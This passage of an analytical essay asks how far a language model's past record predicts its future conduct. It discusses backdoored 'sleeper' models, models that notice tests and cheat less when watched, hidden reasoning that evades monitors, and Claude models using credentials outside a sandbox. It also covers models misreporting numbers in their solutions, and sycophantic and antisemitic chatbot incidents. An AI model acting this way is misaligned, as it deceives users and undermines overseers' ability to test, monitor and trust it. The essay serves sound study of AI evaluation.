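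The researchers had put the condition there deliberately. Their experiment is therefore evidence that ordinary training can fail to remove such a condition, but it doesn't show how often one would arise unintentionally.

Later work was more reassuring. Sara Price and colleagues trained models to change their behaviour when given news headlines from after the end of their training, which required the models to infer that time had passed. The models learned to do this, but standard safety training removed the behaviour more easily than it removed behaviour tied to a fixed phrase, at least in the fairly small models that Price and colleagues used. Researchers at Anthropic also found that they could use a simple measurement of internal activity to detect, very reliably, when one of Hubinger's models was about to misbehave. An engineer who can't find a date in a model's instructions may therefore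 still find a revealing pattern in its internal activity. But she needs to know roughly what to look for, and a condition that someone planted may be easier to find than one that nobody planted.

### Models that notice a test

A model that can recognise a test can behave differently in tests and in ordinary use, even if it doesn't know the date. In December 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release, considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

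If drivers slow down for speed cameras, we can learn little from the photographs of 300 cameras about how fast they drive elsewhere. Suppose that our 300 conversations had been tests like AISI's and that the machine had behaved well in all of them. In about 288, it would have considered that it might be in a test. Only the other 12 would show how it behaves when the thought doesn't occur to it, and 12 successes put the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 22 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for all 300.

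The larger sample might still be a good guide if the model wonders about tests just as often in ordinary use, or if it behaves the same way whatever it suspects. We can't tell from the 96 per cent figure whether either is true. On the second possibility, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three other recent models were between 32 and 36 per cent. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no idea of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

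peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment was small and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Suspecting a test could have a larger effect than these figures suggest, because Fable 5.2 may sometimes have suspected one without the extra line.

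Fable 5.2 hardly ever seemed to cheat on most of peralice's other tasks. The automatic graders marked some runs as cheating that looked innocent from the model's descriptions of them, and peralice at first blamed the graders. A closer look showed that the numbers the model said it had used in its solutions were slightly different from the ones in its code. This is the kind of failure C is about, and someone who read only the model's descriptions would have missed it.

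XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagree about whether newer models have behaved better because their training has improved or because they recognise tests. If training is the reason, we should expect the good behaviour to continue in ordinary use, but if the models are recognising tests, it may not. More tests of the same kind won't settle this, because we would expect the models to pass either way.

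We can learn more from one failure than from one success in a test that the model recognises as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in such a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real, because Mythos 5 had reasoned that way while attacking real people.

Engineers can try to predict what a model will do by reading the reasoning that many models write down before they act. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that this is becoming harder, in some respects faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier models managed only six-minute problems. Recent models are also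 better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A model that could notice a test without writing about it would be much harder to catch. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for catching behaviour that requires long reasoning or is hard to hide.

### Traits that change together

Most of these experiments are evidence against predicting language models from what we know about people. One of the best results in favour of doing so comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users computer code with security flaws without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave malicious or alarming answers about 20 per cent of the time, such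 as that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o did not do this.

In a second version of the examples, users said they needed the insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these had no such effect, although the code was just as flawed. The difference was in what the examples suggested about whoever wrote the code. We would expect a programmer who secretly sabotages strangers to behave badly in other ways, but we wouldn't expect that of someone helping a teacher. Someone who expected the same of the two models would have predicted their behavior correctly.

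If traits change together in this way, we can learn about the rest of a machine's conduct from one part of it. If we found that our machine had hidden a bank error, we would have a reason to distrust its medical advice. Good conduct in one area is weaker evidence that the machine will behave well in others. Betley and colleagues also trained a model that gave the malicious answers only when the prompt contained a certain trigger, and otherwise seemed normal. Its bad traits still came together, but a judge who didn't know the trigger would have seen none of them.

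In 2026, Anthropic proposed an explanation called the persona selection model. To continue all kinds of text, a language model has to learn to imitate the characters who appear in it, including honest bookkeepers and swindlers. Later training selects one of these characters, the helpful assistant, and refines it. The assistant we talk to is a character the model plays, and it resembles a person because people wrote the text it came from. On this account, training on secretly flawed code makes the model more likely to play the sort of character who would write such code, along with that character's other traits. Shanahan and two colleagues had similarly suggested in 2023 that we can describe language models in human terms fairly safely if we think of them as playing roles.

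If Anthropic is right, we have reason to apply some of what we know about people to the machine, even though no person is there. The nineteen-year-old in the Turing test should keep sounding nineteen, and an assistant that has been patient for an hour will probably stay patient for the next. Even prediction C gets a little support, because in most human writing, a character who says he would report a bank error does report it.

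But fiction also contains swindlers who talk honestly for many chapters, and the model might be enacting one of them. The proposal also doesn't help much with predicting abilities. GPT-4o could play a poetry teacher without being able to rhyme, just as an actor can play a concert pianist without being able to play the piano.

Han's results also fit poorly with the view that models enact whole characters. If they did, an instruction to adopt a personality should change what a model does as well as how it describes itself. A defender could reply that training, as in Betley's experiment, changes the character more deeply than an instruction does. That may be true, but we would then need to find out which character the training had produced, and we could not rely on the model's own description for that.

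*CogGym* (2026) gives some idea of how well people's answers predict a language model's. It includes 15 published psychology experiments that researchers repeated with new participants. The new participants' average answers matched those of the original participants with a mean R² of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was 0.62. Someone who knew only people's answers could therefore have predicted the model's average answers fairly well, though clearly less well than those of another group of people.

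Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to resemble people in the same experiments as Claude Opus 4.7, though rival companies made the two models. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) describes a similar pattern in how models explain abstract concepts. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned feelings and inner states less, and larger models were not reliably closer to people than smaller ones. The models' answers were much more like one another's than like people's. If that holds for conduct as well, what other language models have done with accounts may be a better guide to what our machine will do with them than anything we know about bookkeepers.

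## What happened with chatbots in public use

Companies keep changing their public chatbots, whereas researchers usually use the same version of a model throughout an experiment. If we predict a chatbot's next answer from last month's conversations, we assume that the chatbot has not changed since then.

A chatbot's behaviour can change for at least four reasons. Its makers can train it further, which changes its weights, the numbers it computes with. The company that operates it can change its instructions or the software around it. A conversation can run longer than usual, or different people can start using the chatbot for different purposes. In the cases below, users knew they were talking to a machine, so they expected it to keep behaving as it had before, not to pass as a person.

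### Bing in long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and let a limited group of people try it. In the first week, 71 per cent of users gave its AI-written answers a thumbs-up, according to Microsoft's post *The new Bing & Edge* (2023).

In longer sessions, of 15 or more questions, Microsoft's chatbot could become repetitive, and users could provoke it into replies that the company had not intended. Kevin Roose, a reporter for The New York Times, talked to it for about two hours, during which it told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

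Microsoft thought that very long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Under either explanation, the same unchanged chatbot could produce both the good short conversations and the strange long ones, so the prediction that failed was B, or at least the part of B about length.

Microsoft added that the strange replies took a lot of prompting, "so most of you won't run into it". That was probably true, since Microsoft later reported that only about 1 per cent of chats had 50 or more messages. But the risk could have been much higher for someone who talked to Bing for two hours. If the chatbot misbehaved in half of the chats with 50 or more messages and in no others, it would misbehave in only one chat in 200 overall, but in half the chats of someone who always had chats that long.

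In the later post, Microsoft also announced a limit of 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day. The limit protected prediction A by preventing anyone from testing B, since even a user who had 300 conversations would not have had a long one. Microsoft soon raised the limits to 6 and 60 and planned to raise them further, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Lengthening conversations gradually is a sensible way to find out how far B holds, but users won't encounter a fault that first appears at the fifteenth question while sessions still end at the sixth.

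### Prime numbers in March and June

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT. They gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked it to think step by step about whether each was prime. The March version was right 84.0 per cent of the time and the June version 51.1 per cent, about as often as guessing would be. The June version called almost every number composite. It had stopped working through the steps, so its average reply fell from 638 characters to 4. Over the same three months, the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

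A language model's answers vary a little even when nobody has changed it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues put the same questions to the same version twice, its answers disagreed 2.8 per cent of the time in one case and 7.0 per cent in another. Variation of that size could not explain a fall of 33 points.

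The first version of the study tested GPT-4 only on primes, and its score fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, pointed out that on a test like that, a model that always guesses "prime" gets nearly everything right, and one that always guesses "composite" gets nearly everything wrong. They concluded that both versions of GPT-4 were guessing, and that its behaviour had changed without any loss of capability.

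They were right about the test, and a revised study added composite numbers. In that study, GPT-4 scored 84 per cent in March and 51 per cent in June. Guessing would give about 50 per cent on the mixed set, but the March version did much better. It scored only 59.6 per cent when Chen and colleagues didn't ask for steps, so most of what GPT-4 had lost by June was the habit of working through the steps when told to. In Block's terms, it had lost a disposition but may have kept the capacity.

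Someone who used the March answers to predict the June ones would have been wrong either way. Prediction A failed here, since the questions were of the same sort and only the version was different. Chen and colleagues complained that outsiders could not tell when or how OpenAI updated its models. But OpenAI let programmers request either version by date, so anyone who needed the old behaviour could have asked for the March version while it was still available.

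### The flattering update

OpenAI had offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT for almost a year when it released a new version on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night as a quick fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

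In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on a combination of training changes. One change rewarded the kind of reply that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the reward that limited flattery.

A user who expected Saturday's conversation to go like Wednesday's was making prediction A, and it failed. OpenAI also made a prediction that failed. Before the release, the company tried the new version on a small number of users, and because they seemed to like it, gave it to everyone. Most other users may well have liked it just as much. OpenAI's mistake was to assume that the model behaved well because users liked it, when people often enjoy flattery without noticing it. Some of the company's expert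 testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but it released the model anyway.

Our 300 judges have the same limitation. They recorded only whether the machine seemed human, so we could not learn from their verdicts whether it had been flattering them, even if we had chosen the judges perfectly at random.

According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed that the model's hidden instructions also differed before and after the withdrawal. But OpenAI had changed those instructions on the Sunday night, so a difference would not show that the old ones caused the flattery.

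### Grok on 8 July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that answers people publicly on the social network X, praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, described four earlier incidents. Even so, someone who had asked Grok 300 ordinary questions by 7 July would hardly have predicted the posts of 8 July.

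xAI apologised for antisemitic posts by its chatbot, Grok, and blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The company said that outdated code had made Grok susceptible to users' posts on X, including extremist views, for 16 hours. It also said that the update was independent of the underlying language model.

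If that is right, the model's weights were the same on 7 and 8 July. Its disposition may also have stayed the same. Bing's chatbot sometimes copied the tone of its users, and Grok may always have been inclined to echo the posts it received, with more and worse posts reaching it on the 8th. Prediction A failed because the operator had changed what went into the model.

Czopek points out that xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions over the weekend of 4 July, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. She thinks Grok's instructions and the material it gathers both probably played a part, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed.

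### New versions of Claude

A new version can also behave much better than its predecessor. Anthropic tested its Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a program from everything outside it. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

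These were tests, not incidents in public use, and Mythos 5.2 may have done better partly because it treated the situation as a possible test. Still, predicting its rate from that of Mythos 5 would have given a figure wrong by a factor of more than twelve, even though the two versions have nearly the same name. Opus 5.5's rate of 3.3 per cent would have been a far better guide, despite the different name.

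A user may also get answers from more than one model without changing chatbots. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. When those safeguards block a request about cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked requests about biology. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, so a question that one model answered in October might go to another in November.

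Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened its help with some requests about AI research, without notifying users. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", as DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports, and Anthropic soon changed the safeguard to notify users when it applied. Until then, a researcher who had found Fable 5 excellent at ordinary programming would have expected too much of it on these requests, while someone who saw only the weak answers would have wrongly concluded that it could do no better.

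### Which machine made the record?

The names of these chatbots are a poor guide to whether we are dealing with the same machine.

| Comparison | Name | Weights | What was different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, short and long sessions | same | same, as far as Microsoft reported | length of the conversation |
| GPT-4, March and June 2023 | same | presumably different | the version |
| GPT-4o, before and after 25 April 2025 | same | different | training, and perhaps instructions |
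| Grok, 7 and 8 July 2025 | same | same, by xAI's account | surrounding software, and perhaps instructions |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | different | same | safeguards |

If we identify a machine by its weights alone, Grok was the same machine on 8 July, yet people who relied on its record still predicted its behaviour wrongly. Counting the instructions and software as well would make it a different machine whenever somebody corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions, so we could hardly ever use its record.

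We can make predictions without defining what counts as the same machine. Suppose a critic praised a restaurant's food in March. We can still rely on the review if the owner has since repainted, but not if the cook has left, even though it is legally the same restaurant. We need to know whether anything that affects the food has changed. Similarly, we can rely on a machine's record if nothing has changed that affects the behaviour we want to predict.

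It is much harder to know what a change to a language model will affect. OpenAI's engineers did not expect their changes to make the model flatter users. Kaplan therefore recommends asking a model the same questions before and after a change. We should also compare two sets of answers from the unchanged model to see how much they vary anyway. In Kaplan's experiments, further training on harmful medical advice hardly altered one small model's answers as long as it reasoned before replying, even when three quarters of the examples were harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the harmful effect appeared. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so they could bring out such a change in a model without changing its weights.

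Researchers may not be testing the same system that the public uses. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's ordinary chat window with the programming interface that researchers normally use to test it. In each conversation, a second language model played a user with delusions or conspiracy theories over 20 exchanges. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the programming interface as in the chat window. When Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same interface, two months apart and under the same name, its behaviour reversed completely. The study covered only 56 conversations, but a wrong prediction in conversations like these could do real harm.

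OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. At that rate, the chance of one on any given day is roughly 1 in 73. If conversation 301 takes place tomorrow, we can nearly ignore updates of this kind, but if it takes place in six months, we should expect two or three first. Kirgis and colleagues note that companies also make many changes silently, so the true risk that someone will alter the machine before conversation 301 is higher.

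The way people use chatbots also changes. Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would chat with Bing for entertainment. In 2025, OpenAI said that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. A tendency to agree with users does little damage when they want a recipe, but more when they are wondering whether to stop taking their medicine.

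### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

More than a billion people now use AI, and on most days nothing like these incidents happens to them. Kirgis and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users by October 2025. Many of them return because it answered them well before, and they are usually right to expect another useful answer. Their return is weaker evidence of good behaviour than of usefulness, because people also return to a chatbot that flatters them.

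We can't work out how often chatbots fail by counting reports of failures, because the number of reports depends on how many conversations take place, what proportion go wrong and what proportion of those anyone reports. For example, 1,000 reports from a billion conversations could mean that one conversation in 10,000 went wrong and people reported one failure in 100, or that one conversation in 100 went wrong and people reported one failure in 10,000.

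Journalists also choose to report strange cases, such as a chatbot declaring its love for a reporter, over ordinary errors, such as a chatbot getting a bus timetable wrong. Some failures go unreported because the user never finds out about them, as with Fable 5's weaker answers.

A company that monitors its own model can better estimate how often it misbehaves, because the company knows how many replies it checked. Anthropic reported that one class of misbehaviour by Mythos 5.1, aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at any goal of its own, occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored replies. This figure counts only what the monitoring caught, and outsiders have to take it on trust. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, a billion replies would still include 100,000 cases, so a chatbot could be the subject of frequent news stories and still be very reliable for any one user.

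But a billion good conversations are less reassuring than they sound, because many can go wrong at once. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the change reached everyone within two days. We can use earlier conversations to predict the next one with the same version, but to predict whether the next update will go well, we have to count earlier updates, which are far fewer. Even if all five of GPT-4o's major updates had gone well, Laplace's rule would give the next one only a 6 in 7 chance of going well, or about 86 per cent.
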